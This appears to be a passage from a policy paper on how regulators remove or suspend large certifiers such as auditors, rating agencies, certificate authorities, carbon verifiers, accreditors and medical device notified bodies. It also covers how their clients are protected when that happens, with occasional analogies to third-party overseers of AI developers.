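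Regulators were slow to decide to remove BF Borgers, though the removal itself was quick. PCAOB inspectors had found deficiencies in 89 percent of the firm's audits they examined in 2019, and in all of those they examined in 2021 and 2022 (Ho, *SEC Issues Staff Statement to Assist Companies Affected by Permanent Bar*, 2024). Canada's audit regulator, CPAB, tried intermediate measures of the kind found in an enforcement pyramid. It ordered the firm to find the root causes of its failures, adopt a quality plan and review its client list, with deadlines starting in November 2023 (CPAB, *Enforcement Report*, 2024). It also barred the firm from operating in Canada.

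Meanwhile, BF Borgers's public clients rose from 80 to 168, with a single partner responsible for 147 audits, according to an inspection report quoted in Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* (2024). By the formula in the earlier illustration, letting the firm double made its removal more than four times as disruptive. A ban on new clients after the 2019 inspections would have prevented most of this growth without harming any existing client.

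### Shutting a rating agency out of part of its market

The credit rating industry is even more concentrated than auditing. Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch account for well over 90 percent of the outstanding ratings issued by agencies registered with the SEC. Clark and Hadfield used this industry as their example of where a threat had lost credibility. The SEC has never revoked the registration of any of the three, but it has barred a small agency and a large one from part of the market.

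Egan-Jones, the small agency, applied in 2008 for official status as a rater of governments and of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans. It told the SEC that it already had 150 ratings of asset-backed securities and 50 of governments, when it had made no such ratings publicly available. In January 2013, it accepted an 18-month bar from acting as a registered agency in both fields, but it could still rate banks, insurers and other companies.

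S&P's case, two years later, concerned bonds backed by pools of commercial mortgages. The SEC found that in 2011 S&P had loosened its rating method to win business and hidden the change from investors. S&P agreed not to rate new deals in the largest class of these bonds for a year. It also paid more than $58 million to the SEC and $19 million to New York and Massachusetts.

Egan-Jones received a longer and broader exclusion than S&P, although S&P had misled investors about ratings they were using. This isn't clear evidence of favoritism toward the larger firm, because Egan-Jones had misled the SEC about its qualifications in the same fields it was barred from, and it did little business in them. The bar probably hurt its reputation more than its fee income.

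S&P's exclusion disrupted very little, because Moody's, Fitch and several newer agencies could rate the new deals. The SEC could therefore carry out the threat easily, but S&P could also withstand the punishment. The $77 million was about 3 percent of its ratings revenue for 2014, and the year-long ban affected one product out of hundreds. S&P had already lost much of its business in that product after withdrawing ratings in 2011, so investors and bond issuers had arguably punished it before the SEC did.

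A large payment can hurt a firm more than restrictions on its license. Two weeks after the SEC settlement, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department and a group of states over its ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. This was almost 18 times as much as it paid in the earlier settlement, and it didn't force anyone to find a new rating agency.

In 2022, the SEC penalized both Egan-Jones and S&P for breaking rules on conflicts of interest. These offenses differed from the earlier ones, and each agency might have broken more rules without the first sanction. Still, a short exclusion from part of the market evidently did not make either agency follow all the other rules.

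Auditors have faced partial sanctions too. In 2004, an SEC judge barred EY from accepting new public audit clients for six months because it had gone into business with a software company it audited. EY kept all its existing clients. Regulators can use this sanction even against one of the Big Four, and a longer ban would hurt considerably more.

### Are large firms spared, or do they fail less badly?

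*PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the PCAOB moved against 97 audit firms at once in November 2026, the largest mass revocation in its history. No Big Four firm has lost its right to audit US public companies since Andersen's collapse. This contrast is weak evidence that regulators remove small firms and spare large ones, because few audit firms are large and most of the 97 must therefore be small. A fair test would compare firms of different sizes that failed equally badly.

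PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 26 percent of the US Big Four audits they examined in 2023 and about 20 percent in 2024, compared with 100 percent for BF Borgers. Inspectors often pick risky audits, so none of these figures describes a firm's typical work. A defective audit of a giant bank can also harm far more people than a defective audit of a small mining company. But no inspection has found a Big Four firm inventing most of its audits, and a regulator that ignored firm size would still have removed BF Borgers first.

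Between 2015 and 2017, some senior staff at KPMG used stolen information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, so that they could improve the paperwork beforehand. This undermined the regulator's ability to detect bad audits. In 2019, the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for this and for cheating on internal training exams, but placed no limit on its audit work. Several of the staff involved faced criminal charges. A small firm that did the same might well have lost its registration, although the offense is so unusual that there is no close comparison.

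Defenders of the large firms can reply that their partners fear more than revocation. Ascher (2008), in *The Audit Industry*, says the Big Four may be the "world's weakest oligopoly", because governments regulate them heavily and investors bring enormous lawsuits when an audit fails. Courts can award damages in those lawsuits without a regulator's permission. Clients can also leave whenever they lose confidence, as hundreds of Andersen's did within months. On this view, large auditors have good reason to be careful even if they are sure the SEC would never remove them, which may partly explain their lower deficiency rate.

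The risk that worried clients will leave is a good argument against calling the Big Four immune, but clients can leave only if another auditor is available. In GAO's 2008 survey, 82 percent of the largest companies said they had three or fewer auditors to choose from. Andersen's clients left a firm under indictment, and prosecutors have since been more reluctant to indict large auditors. Lawsuits have a similar weakness, since a judgment big enough to bankrupt one of the four would leave its clients with few alternatives, just as a revocation would.

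Removing another large audit firm would also be harder than removing Andersen. If the four remaining firms were equal in size, each of the three survivors would have to grow by a third to absorb the lost firm's work, compared with a quarter when Andersen was one of five. Independence rules would also prevent some clients from using one or more of the survivors. GAO reported in 2008 that the SEC, the PCAOB and the Justice Department were prepared to limit the disruption if the market lost another large firm, but their ability to do so has not been tested.

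## Which large certifiers were removed or suspended, and what made it possible?

In 2017, Google and other browser makers decided to stop trusting Symantec, which had issued almost a third of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Between 2008 and 2010, a United Nations board suspended three of the leading firms that approved carbon credits. Arthur Andersen lost its right to audit because a conviction triggered an automatic ban, but the browser makers and the UN board chose to act, so size alone can't protect a certifier from removal or suspension.

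### How browsers decide whom to trust

A certificate authority vouches for the identity of websites. A bank, for example, proves to the authority that it controls its web address, and the authority issues it a digital certificate. When somebody visits the bank's site, the browser checks that the certificate comes from an authority on a list kept by the browser's maker. If it doesn't, the visitor sees a full-page warning and will probably leave. Without this check, an attacker could impersonate the bank and read whatever its customers typed.

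Websites choose their certificate authority and often pay it. The licensors are private companies, mainly Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft, and they call removal "distrust". Google's browser, Chrome, has 78 percent of the market, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, so a certificate authority that Chrome distrusts has little left to sell to public websites.

Not long before Symantec's removal, Schneier (2014), in *Economic Failures of HTTPS Encryption*, quoted researchers who had concluded that browsers were "unable to revoke trust in major CAs" because these authorities were too big to fail. Browser makers had already removed DigiNotar, but it was small.

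### DigiNotar, removed within days

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, had a tiny share of the world's website certificates, but it was important to the Dutch state, which used its certificates for tax assessments and the national login system. Notaries and bailiffs also used them to make entries in the land register.

Hackers had broken into DigiNotar by mid-June 2011. The company noticed on July 19 and canceled the fake certificates it found, but it missed one for Google. It did not tell the public about the breach until August 30. Investigators counted 531 fake certificates for 344 web domains, and about 300,000 Gmail accounts, mostly in Iran, appeared to have been compromised. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that the web servers ran outdated software and that a single weak password gave access to all the servers that issued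 certificates.

Within days of the announcement, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla moved to reject every DigiNotar certificate. Ordinary websites could buy a replacement elsewhere, but switching was much harder for the Dutch government. Its interior minister went on television at one in the morning to say the internet was no longer safe. The state took over DigiNotar's operations and in effect told 17 million citizens to go back to pen and paper. About 58,000 certificates needed replacing.

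The government also arranged for Microsoft to hold back the update that would reject DigiNotar's certificates (Computers & Law, 2013). This let possibly compromised traffic between citizens and the state continue while officials looked for new suppliers. According to the article, neither the takeover nor the deal with Microsoft had a clear legal basis.

OPTA, the Dutch telecommunications regulator, ended DigiNotar's registration on September 14 and gave it two weeks to withdraw its remaining regulated certificates. DigiNotar challenged this in court, and so did the notaries and bailiffs who depended on it, much as Hadfield and Clark had imagined a client lobbying for its overseer. The court rejected their challenges, and DigiNotar was bankrupt three weeks after it admitted the breach.

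Another authority, Comodo, had kept its status after a breach that March. Intruders had used its Italian partners to obtain nine fake certificates for sites including Google and Yahoo. According to SSLMate, Comodo had let resellers check who controlled a web address but stopped after the breach. Comodo was also much bigger. Under its later name, Sectigo, it had 40.7 percent of the market in January 2016, according to W3Techs' *Market share yearly trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026). Its size may have helped it keep its status, but nine fake certificates issued through partners are a much smaller failure than 531 issued from an authority's own servers and kept quiet for six weeks.

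### Symantec, removed in stages

Symantec is the better test of whether a large certifier can be removed. The encyclopedia article *Certificate authority* cites a survey in which the company had just under a third of all certificates and 44 percent of the valid ones on the million busiest sites. The other authorities had to grow by half to absorb a third of the market, which is more than the remaining auditors would have to grow if one of the Big Four disappeared.

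On January 19, 2017, a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to some questionable Symantec certificates. The count grew from 127 to 30,000 as Google's Chrome team asked more questions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google To Distrust Symantec Certificates*. Symantec had let several outside organizations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that their security was deficient. There had been another incident in 2015.

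Google's first proposal, that March, was fast. SANS Internet Storm Center describes how each new version of Chrome would have rejected younger certificates than the last, starting in June with those more than 33 months old and reaching those over 21 months old by September. After months of public argument, Google settled on a slower plan in late July, which it set out in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017):

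- From December 1, 2017, Chrome would not accept new certificates from Symantec's old systems.
- In April 2018, it would reject certificates issued before June 2016, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* calls the most at risk.
- In October 2018, it would reject all the rest.

Symantec's size seems to have given its clients more time, but it did not prevent the company's removal. The last step of the removal came 15 months after the final plan and 21 months after the first public complaint.

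Any trusted authority could issue a replacement certificate, so clients didn't have to queue as they did in the example with 40 clients. But in October 2018, Mozilla postponed the last step in Firefox because more than 1 percent of the million most popular sites still had Symantec certificates that it was about to reject, even though they had had over a year to replace them. As in the earlier illustration, clients who ignored the grace period gave Mozilla a reason to extend it, though Chrome went ahead anyway.

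Symantec had agreed to let an independent partner issue its certificates while it rebuilt its own systems. It picked a competitor, DigiCert, and then decided to sell DigiCert the whole business. The sale made the move easier for clients, who could stay with the same supplier under new management. Google allowed new certificates to rely on Symantec's old identity checks, but limited those certificates to 13 months. An AI developer's next overseer could similarly accept inherited test results for a while and then test again.

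The sale also reduced the punishment. An overseer that can sell its client list before removal takes full effect loses less than *V*, the whole value of its license, so it has somewhat less reason to be careful.

### Entrust and the cut-off date

By 2024, browser makers had a gentler way to remove an authority, which *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (CLOSURE, 2025) explains. The main browsers now require authorities to enter each certificate in a public log, which returns a signed timestamp. A browser maker can therefore announce a date and reject only certificates first logged after it. A removed authority can't get around the cut-off by backdating a certificate, because the log's timestamp would show when it was logged.

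Existing certificates keep working until they expire. In 2024, a certificate could last at most 398 days, so the last of them would expire about 13 months after the cut-off. Clients who missed the announcement find out when they try to renew and their authority can't sell them a certificate that browsers will trust.

The same technique can deal with a break-in. If hackers got into an authority in May and the browser maker finds out in July, it can set the cut-off in April to block any fake certificates while still accepting the older ones. Hackers broke into DigiNotar before such logs existed, so browsers had to reject all of its certificates.

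Google used this method on Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, though it had only a small share of the web's certificates. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (June 27, 2024), Google announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after October 31. It later moved the date to November 11 to match a Chrome release. Google accused Entrust of six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Much of this was already public. A few hours before the announcement, Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) had described persistent problems going back to 2020.

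Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) blames a misreading of the industry's rules and says that Entrust's attempt to fix this caused further errors, none of them related to security. This defense was unlikely to persuade browser makers, who complained that Entrust did not keep its commitments. In early 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

CLOSURE reports no unexpected warnings for visitors after the removal of Entrust or another authority, GLOBALTRUST, whereas Symantec's removal caused some. This is partly because Entrust and GLOBALTRUST were much smaller. Entrust's clients could also take longer to switch than Symantec's, who had 15 months at most. The cut-off for Entrust came four and a half months after the announcement, but a website that renewed just before then could keep its certificate until December 2025, nearly 18 months after the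 announcement.

The method works only in software that can apply it. Larisch, Aqeel and colleagues point out in *No Root Store Left Behind* that systems such as Debian and Android copy their lists from the main browser makers, and that these copies are often out of date. These systems also can't always apply partial restrictions, such as trusting an authority for only some web addresses.

### The removals of 2025 and 2026

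On May 30, 2025, Google announced that it would remove Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock, with a cut-off only two months away. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives almost the same grounds as for Entrust, although the troubling behavior went back about a year, compared with six years for Entrust.

An authority that knows it will be removed has little reason to keep behaving well. The Chrome Root Program's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) therefore warned both companies that Chrome might remove them sooner or restrict them further if they broke the rules in the meantime.

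Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority, lost its place in 2026 because it missed the June deadline for Chrome's new requirement that authorities keep website certificates separate from other kinds. In its incident report, clopez (2026), in *Firmaprofesional*, it admitted that it had not answered three earlier messages from Chrome. It did not contest the removal. By the end of August, a month before the cut-off, it was issuing all its website certificates through DigiCert, and 948 old ones were still valid. Another authority, Izenpe, asked Chrome in 2025 to postpone the removal of its old system. Chrome set a cut-off date instead, and Izenpe also moved its clients to an outside provider.

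| Authority | Decision announced | Cut-off or last step | Certificates already issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | September 2011 | Within days | Rejected, with a delay for Dutch government services |
| Symantec | July 2017 | October 2018 | Rejected in two stages |
| Entrust | June 2024 | November 2024 | Valid until they expire |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | May 2025 | July 2025 | Valid until they expire |
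| Firmaprofesional | July 2026 | September 2026 | Valid until they expire |

Browser makers have become quicker and more practiced at removing certificate authorities. But Symantec is the only authority in the table that was among the largest when it was removed, so the recent cases show that removal has become routine for small authorities and are much weaker evidence about large ones.

### Three carbon verifiers, suspended one at a time

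The Clean Development Mechanism was a UN scheme that let projects in developing countries, such as wind farms, earn carbon credits. Richer countries and their companies bought the credits to meet their emissions targets. Private verifiers vetted each project before the UN registered it, and later checked how much the project had cut emissions. The project developer chose and paid the verifier, as a company does its auditor. An executive board accredited the verifiers and could suspend them.

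In late November 2008, the board suspended the market leader, DNV of Norway, which had vetted nearly half of the projects registered by then. Inspectors had found fault with how it assigned qualified staff and reviewed its own work. In September 2009, the board suspended the British arm of SGS, which couldn't show that it had checked some projects properly or that the people who checked them were qualified. It suspended TÜV SÜD of Germany in March 2010, partly for approving projects even though it doubted that they needed the credits to go ahead. Credits for a wind farm that someone would have built anyway don't represent any further cut in emissions.

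All three regained accreditation within a few months. Until then, they could not submit new projects for registration, so developers had to wait or hire someone else. Other verifiers were already short of qualified staff, so waiting may often have been the better choice.

Under the scheme's rules, a verifier's suspension did not affect projects that the UN had already registered unless the board found serious deficiencies in the reports on those particular projects. If a faulty report had led the UN to issue too many credits, the verifier had to buy and hand over enough credits to cover the excess. The verifier therefore bore part of the cost of its bad work, while its past clients bore hardly any.

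The timing of the suspensions also helped. DNV was reinstated by February 2009 and SGS by December, so the board never had two of the three suspended at once. If it had suspended them together, developers would have had very few certifiers to choose from, which is the "too many to fail" problem on a small scale. It is unclear whether the board planned this.

The suspensions are weaker evidence that the threat improved anyone's work. The board found problems with staff qualifications at SGS ten months after it suspended DNV over similar ones. Some of SGS's failures may date from before DNV's suspension, and the board may have been inspecting more closely. But the suspension of a market leader evidently did not lead its competitors to fix all their problems in time. A suspension of a few months is also a much milder penalty than Symantec's, and the board never had to show that it would permanently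 remove a verifier that large.

### What made removal possible

The DigiNotar case is an unusually clear test of whether removing a certifier depends on its clients having readily available substitutes, because the same company failed in the same way in both of its markets. Websites could get new certificates from dozens of other authorities, and browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates within days. The Dutch state had no quick replacement for its special certificates, so it asked for a delay, even though the certificates might have been compromised. The largest companies also have no quick replacement for their auditors.

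The web has fewer substitutes for a large certificate authority today than the number of authorities suggests. In November 2026, Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates automatically, had 67.5 percent of the market by W3Techs' count. If it disappeared, its competitors would have to grow to about three times their present size. This may be more feasible than it sounds, because computers issue certificates much faster than people audit accounts. But Unmitigated Risk's *TOFU and the Web* predicts a massive failure across the web if any of the five largest authorities failed. It recommends that all authorities use one standard system for issuing certificates, so that websites could easily switch between them. Removing Let's Encrypt would be a far harder decision for a browser maker than removing Symantec was for Google.

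Sparing existing approvals makes removal easier but isn't essential. The authorities acted against Symantec and BF Borgers even though Symantec's clients eventually had to replace every old certificate and BF Borgers' clients had to pay for new audits of past years. Google did have to allow over a year, however. Clients resist hardest when they have to act quickly. Unmitigated Risk's *CA Misissuance* reports that when DigiCert had to cancel faulty certificates it had issued on short notice, one client went to court to stop it. In *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA*, a discussion about retiring one of Chunghwa's old certificates, a participant warned of serious harm to customers of the web services company Cloudflare. Others replied that those sites had another valid way to be trusted, but suggested using cut-off dates in the future.

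Google will still force clients to replace existing certificates when it thinks the danger is great enough. In December 2026, it announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will reject every certificate that depends on an authority's key of the P-256 type. The change is technical and not a punishment, but the affected websites have little more than three months to get a new certificate.

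Public evidence of failure probably helps an authority defend a decision more than it helps the authority make one. Anyone could read the complaints against Symantec and Entrust before Google acted, but the carbon board relied mostly on its own inspections, and that was enough. An authority does need evidence of some kind, though. Browser makers kept trusting DigiNotar for the six weeks that it hid its break-in.

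Who is harmed by the disruption also matters. When a bank's certificate stops working, the bank loses business, but Google doesn't, at least not directly. The Dutch government, one of DigiNotar's most important clients, negotiated a delay. OPTA, which regulated DigiNotar but did not depend on it in the same way, ended the company's registration within two weeks of the government's takeover.

However, if only one browser rejects a popular site, users may blame the browser and switch to another. Browser makers therefore have a good reason to act together, and Chromium describes Symantec's removal as the result of a consensus among them. Independence from the clients also doesn't guarantee fairness. Google runs its own certificate authority, so it has a commercial interest in a market it polices.

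Practice is the hardest of these features to assess, because the first removal in any series has no precedent. The carbon board suspended DNV without ever having suspended a market leader before, and the Department of Education removed ACICS without a precedent. But repeated use seems to make the next removal easier. Browser makers have removed an authority about every 15 months on average, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Browser Distrust*, and they now have a standard method and standard instructions for clients. The Department of Education, by contrast, had to defend its first attempt in court and lost.

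Certificate authorities found only 9 percent of the 1,690 compliance incidents in Unmitigated Risk's survey, which covers 2014 to 2025, while browser makers and others who run lists of trusted authorities found 52 percent. This is discouraging, because an authority that expects to be removed for repeated failures should be watching for its own mistakes. Governance failures, such as missed deadlines and breaches of an authority's own policies, rose from 21 percent of incidents in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025, though this may partly reflect closer scrutiny and a fall in the share of technical errors.

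Slow enforcement could be one reason. Of the 16 removals in the survey, 14 involved failures to comply with the rules, and the median time from an authority's first recorded incident to its removal was 3.2 years. Oversight has also declined. Mozilla took part in the discussion of 79 percent of incidents in 2017 but 8 percent in 2025, and Chrome, which now does most of this work, took part in 18 percent. An authority may reasonably expect that nobody will look closely at its mistakes for years, even where removal is a realistic threat.

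## How can clients be protected when their overseer is removed?

An authority that removes an overseer can keep the clients' existing approvals valid for a while, or it can arrange beforehand for someone else to take over the overseer's work. US college accreditation and European medical device certification rely mostly on the first method.

### The 18-month rule for colleges

When the US Department of Education removes an accreditor, the secretary of education can choose to keep the accreditor's colleges eligible for federal student aid for up to 18 months (*20 USC 1099c*). The secretary can cut off an individual college sooner if it fails to meet its obligations, but can't extend the 18 months under this provision. Kydland and Prescott would probably approve of that restriction on officials' discretion. But the June 2018 deadline for colleges accredited by ACICS no longer applied after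 Education Secretary Betsy DeVos restored the accreditor's recognition.

Eighteen months is a short time for a college to get a new accreditation. The U.S. Department of Education tells colleges that another accreditor must put each of them through its normal full review. Christopher Burnett, a researcher at the University of Houston, told Higher Ed Dive that this takes between 18 months and two years. A college that applied on the day of the removal could therefore miss the deadline even if it did everything right. This is consistent with the situation in June 2018, when most of the colleges without a new accreditor were in the last stage of a review.

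ACICS's colleges had more than 18 months' warning because that period starts only with the final decision, after any appeal to the secretary. Department staff recommended removing ACICS two years before the colleges' first deadline, and they reported its later failures about three years before the second deadline of February 2024. The slow procedure weakened the threat to ACICS, but it also gave its colleges extra time to move.

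In December 2016, the U.S. Department of Education's *Education Department Establishes Enhanced Federal Aid Participation Requirements for ACICS-accredited Colleges* set out conditions for the continued aid. Colleges had ten days to accept a new agreement. Within 30 days they had to submit a "teach-out plan", which describes how students could finish their programs elsewhere if the college closed. They also had to report recent investigations and keep following the rules that ACICS had enforced.

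The department also set milestones on the way to a new accreditation. A college that missed them could have to sign agreements with other colleges to take its students, limit new enrollment, or post a letter of credit, a bank's promise to cover taxpayers' losses if the college closed. In the earlier illustration with 40 clients, a grace period did more harm than immediate revocation if everyone waited until the end to start looking for a new overseer. Milestones discourage this by penalizing delay from the first months.

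The department was stricter in 2022. It barred every remaining ACICS college from enrolling students who couldn't finish within the 18 months and required each to post a letter of credit sized to its risk, Higher Ed Dive reported. These rules protect students, but a four-year college can hardly recruit anyone under the enrollment limit, and at least ten of the remaining colleges were four-year. Nicholas Kent, who then represented for-profit colleges, warned that the restrictions could force some colleges to close. If one did, taxpayers would bear part of the cost, because students whose college closes can apply to have their federal loans canceled.

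It is unclear how well the department enforced the enrollment limit. In May 2023, a journalist from Republic Report, a site critical of for-profit colleges, posed as a prospective student and called several of the affected colleges. *With ACICS Closing Soon, What's Going On With Its Remaining Schools?* (2023) reports that an admissions representative at the University of North America described programs that would end in July 2025, 17 months after the deadline. That college enrolls many foreign students, who generally can't get federal aid anyway. Another, Southern Technical College, said it made new students sign a form explaining that their program was not currently eligible for aid. A few phone calls can't establish how common violations were, and the department did not answer the journalist's questions.

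The grace period is also limited to federal student aid. The law firm Cooley's *ED Senior Department Official Terminates Federal Recognition of ACICS* notes that some states let a college operate only if a recognized accreditor approves it. Some occupations require a degree from an accredited program to take the licensing exam. Student visas, veterans' benefits and the terms of a college's bank loans could depend on accreditation too. Virginia adopted the federal 18-month period in its own rules, and Congress allowed a similar period for veterans' benefits, but other states indicated that they might have to act against the colleges. An AI developer could have the same problem if its insurers, government customers or other states relied on its overseer's approval.

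### When a medical device certifier loses its designation

In the EU, the manufacturer of a medium- or high-risk medical device needs a certificate from a notified body, which it chooses and pays. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sets out when certificates remain valid after the body that issued them stops serving as a notified body.

| What happens to the notified body | How long its certificates stay valid | Main conditions |
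|---|---|---|
| A national authority suspends or restricts it | During the suspension, which can last a year and be renewed once | The authority finds no safety issue and sets a timeline for repairs, or the body issues no related certificates meanwhile and a capable body monitors the old ones |
| It stops work by choice | Nine months | Another body accepts responsibility in writing and completes a full assessment in that time |
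| A national authority withdraws its designation | Nine months, with extensions of three months at a time that total no more than twelve | The manufacturer's national authority finds no safety issue, and another body accepts responsibility immediately and will finish its assessment within twelve months of the withdrawal |

After a suspension or withdrawal, these protections don't cover certificates that the body should never have issued. The body must tell its clients about the suspension or withdrawal within ten days. The EU adopted these rules in 2017 and is now revising the regulation that contains them. Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

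A college can spend its whole grace period without any accreditor agreeing to take it. A device manufacturer can't put off the search, because it needs another notified body's written commitment to qualify for the nine-month grace period. The new body takes responsibility for the devices immediately and does the slower full assessment afterwards, so the devices don't spend those months under a discredited certifier.

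The rule doesn't create capacity, though. In the 40-client illustration, rivals could take on two clients a month, or 24 in a year. If they promised only what they could deliver, the other 16 clients would get no grace period. The rule should therefore work well when a small notified body fails and much less well when one of the largest does. Of the 41 notified bodies in the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, their trade association, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each under the new regulations by the end of 2025, and 33 had issued fewer than 300.

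Before 2017, national regulators had to improvise. Brennan (2016), *What to do if a Device Manufacturer's Notified Body Halts Operations*, describes how France dealt with a growing number of closures when neither French nor EU law covered the certificates left behind. The French regulator let manufacturers keep selling for up to 12 months if they declared that their devices still met the requirements, named a new notified body and showed that they had started its process. *Can A Device Remain On EU Market When Its Notified Body Ceases*, in the trade publication Medtech Insight, raised the question of whether such arrangements would leave products on sale with no notified body responsible for them. The 2017 rule closes that gap by requiring the successor to take responsibility from the start, and the EU later put a similar rule into its AI Act.

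### How stricter supervision ended in a queue

The EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies after a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Up to 400,000 women received the implants. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), authorities discovered the fraud only in 2010, partly because nobody had tested the implants in a laboratory and notified bodies always announced their inspections in advance.

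From 2013, joint teams from several countries and the Commission audited notified bodies. They found between 5 and 20 failings at each body, and about half of the countries had a body with major failings. Maxwell (2013), in *Notified bodies dropping like flies*, reported that authorities had penalized at least five of the first twelve bodies audited by that October. They mostly used partial sanctions, such as suspensions and limits on what a body could certify. By mid-2014 the joint audits had led to only one complete removal, but several other bodies had stopped work voluntarily.

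The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in September 2013, according to Medical Xpress' *EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal* (2013). Under the main directive, the number fell from 73 to 63 in the year to July 2015. In Yeo's *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015), Team-NB's director attributes the withdrawals to audits, mergers and some bodies' inability to meet the new rules. By December 2020, 49 were left, not counting Turkey's, according to *Overview of NBs at Each Stage of the Process* (2020).

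The 2017 regulation then required every notified body to apply for a new designation, and most existing certificates had to be replaced under stricter standards. Some bodies didn't apply. Lloyd's Register's certification company, for example, left the field, according to RAPS's *EC Designates Third Notified Body Under MDR*. The EU therefore created a lot of new work when few bodies were allowed to do it.

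| Date | Notified bodies designated under the 2017 regulation | Applications received | New certificates issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| October 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |

The figures for 2020 and 2023 come from a survey reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The shortage of notified bodies was only one cause of the queue. Three quarters of the files manufacturers submitted lacked half the information a notified body needed to begin, and the pandemic had interrupted inspections and clinical studies.

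The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)10* (2023) reports that 21,376 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024, but notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. Hospitals could have run short of devices that nobody considered dangerous. The Commission proposed an extension in January 2023, and it became law in March.

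The extension gives manufacturers of the riskiest devices, including many implants, until December 2027, and others until December 2028. To qualify, they had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign a contract with one by September 2024. The extension doesn't cover devices that present an unacceptable risk or whose design has changed significantly.

No authority had revoked a large notified body's designation in this case, but the EU faced the same kind of decision as in the "too many to fail" problem. Thousands of clients were about to lose their approval at the same time, and the EU gave way. It changed the original deadline in about three months, even though the deadline was set in legislation, which should be harder to change than an official's promise.

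The extension was supposed to give manufacturers and notified bodies time to catch up. In August 2023, Team-NB called it generous and said that notified bodies could finish all the remaining work in time, but complained that many manufacturers were not applying. Team-NB later warned, in a paper summarized by the consultancy Emergo by UL, that the transition was still slow or had even stopped for many manufacturers. In 2026, RAPS reported that notified bodies had cut staff because they had less work.

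Team-NB's members earn their fees from applications, so they have a reason to blame manufacturers for delay. The slowdown is also smaller than the growth rates suggest. The number of certificates grew by about 100 percent in 2024 and 45 percent in 2025, but notified bodies issued almost as many in 2025 (about 5,200) as in the year before (about 5,600). A study for the Commission attributes the slowdown to the complexity of medical device regulation. The staff cuts are still a bad sign, because if a large notified body lost its designation, the others would need those people to take on its clients.

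### Planning for a removal in advance

Banks offer a model for planning ahead. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest US banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", that explain how each could go bankrupt without bringing down the financial system. Regulators can reject a plan and penalize the bank. In December 2016, they barred Wells Fargo from buying nonbank companies or setting up new foreign banking units until it fixed its plan.

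An overseer's wind-down plan could list its clients, the state of each one's tests and the staff who would have to stay until the last client left. It could also commit the overseer to release staff and clients from contracts that stop them from moving to a rival. After Andersen's indictment, rivals hired whole offices of its auditors, which probably helped its clients more than any deadline extension could have. The overseer would need to set aside money for salaries, since its income would disappear as clients left. Clients would presumably pay for this through higher fees.

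A plan doesn't guarantee that the authority will use it. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse when the bank got into trouble in March 2023, but they arranged a state-supported takeover by its rival UBS instead. Officials with a good plan for removing an overseer could likewise prefer another option when the overseer fails.

Clients could also name a backup overseer before anything goes wrong. Investors in bundles of loans sometimes pay for a "backup servicer" that takes over collecting payments if the first company fails. The cheapest kind only signs a contract, while a more expensive kind receives data regularly so that it can start work quickly. An AI developer could likewise pay a second overseer to keep up with its systems and test results. This would cost less than hiring two overseers to do the full work. The backup might also notice if the first overseer was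 careless, though it would have a commercial reason to exaggerate what it noticed.

Many clients may name the same backup, which would weaken this protection. If all 40 clients in the illustration choose an overseer that can take on two a month, moving them all will still take 20 months. The licensing authority would have to add up the promises each backup has made and reject those it couldn't keep. An overseer with most of the market might have no adequate backup.

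Whoever takes over needs the old overseer's records. EU law makes the national authority responsible for preserving a failed notified body's files and giving other authorities access to them on request. Having overseers deposit records with the authority during normal operation would be safer, because an overseer whose license has just been revoked could lose, withhold or alter them. The records should include raw test results as well as conclusions, so that a new overseer that distrusts the old work can repeat a sample of the tests and compare the results.

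Hadfield and Clark suggest capping overseers' market shares. The authority should base any such cap on how many clients the rivals could absorb, rather than on a fixed percentage of the market. But a cap can do harm while overseers are scarce. If the EU had imposed a strict one in 2021, the few notified bodies that could certify manufacturers' devices would have had to turn some manufacturers away.

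### Can the regulator do the work itself?

Regulators often don't want to protect the clients of a removed overseer. When notified bodies were closing in 2016, the French regulator insisted that replacing them was not its job, because a notified body and its client have a private contract. The US Department of Education went a little further with the colleges ACICS had accredited, monitoring them more closely during the grace period, but it never accredited them itself.

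In 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped letting Boeing's staff issue the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft and had its own inspectors issue them instead. It did the same for the 787 in 2022, after Boeing had found production defects. In September 2025, the FAA returned part of this task to Boeing, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

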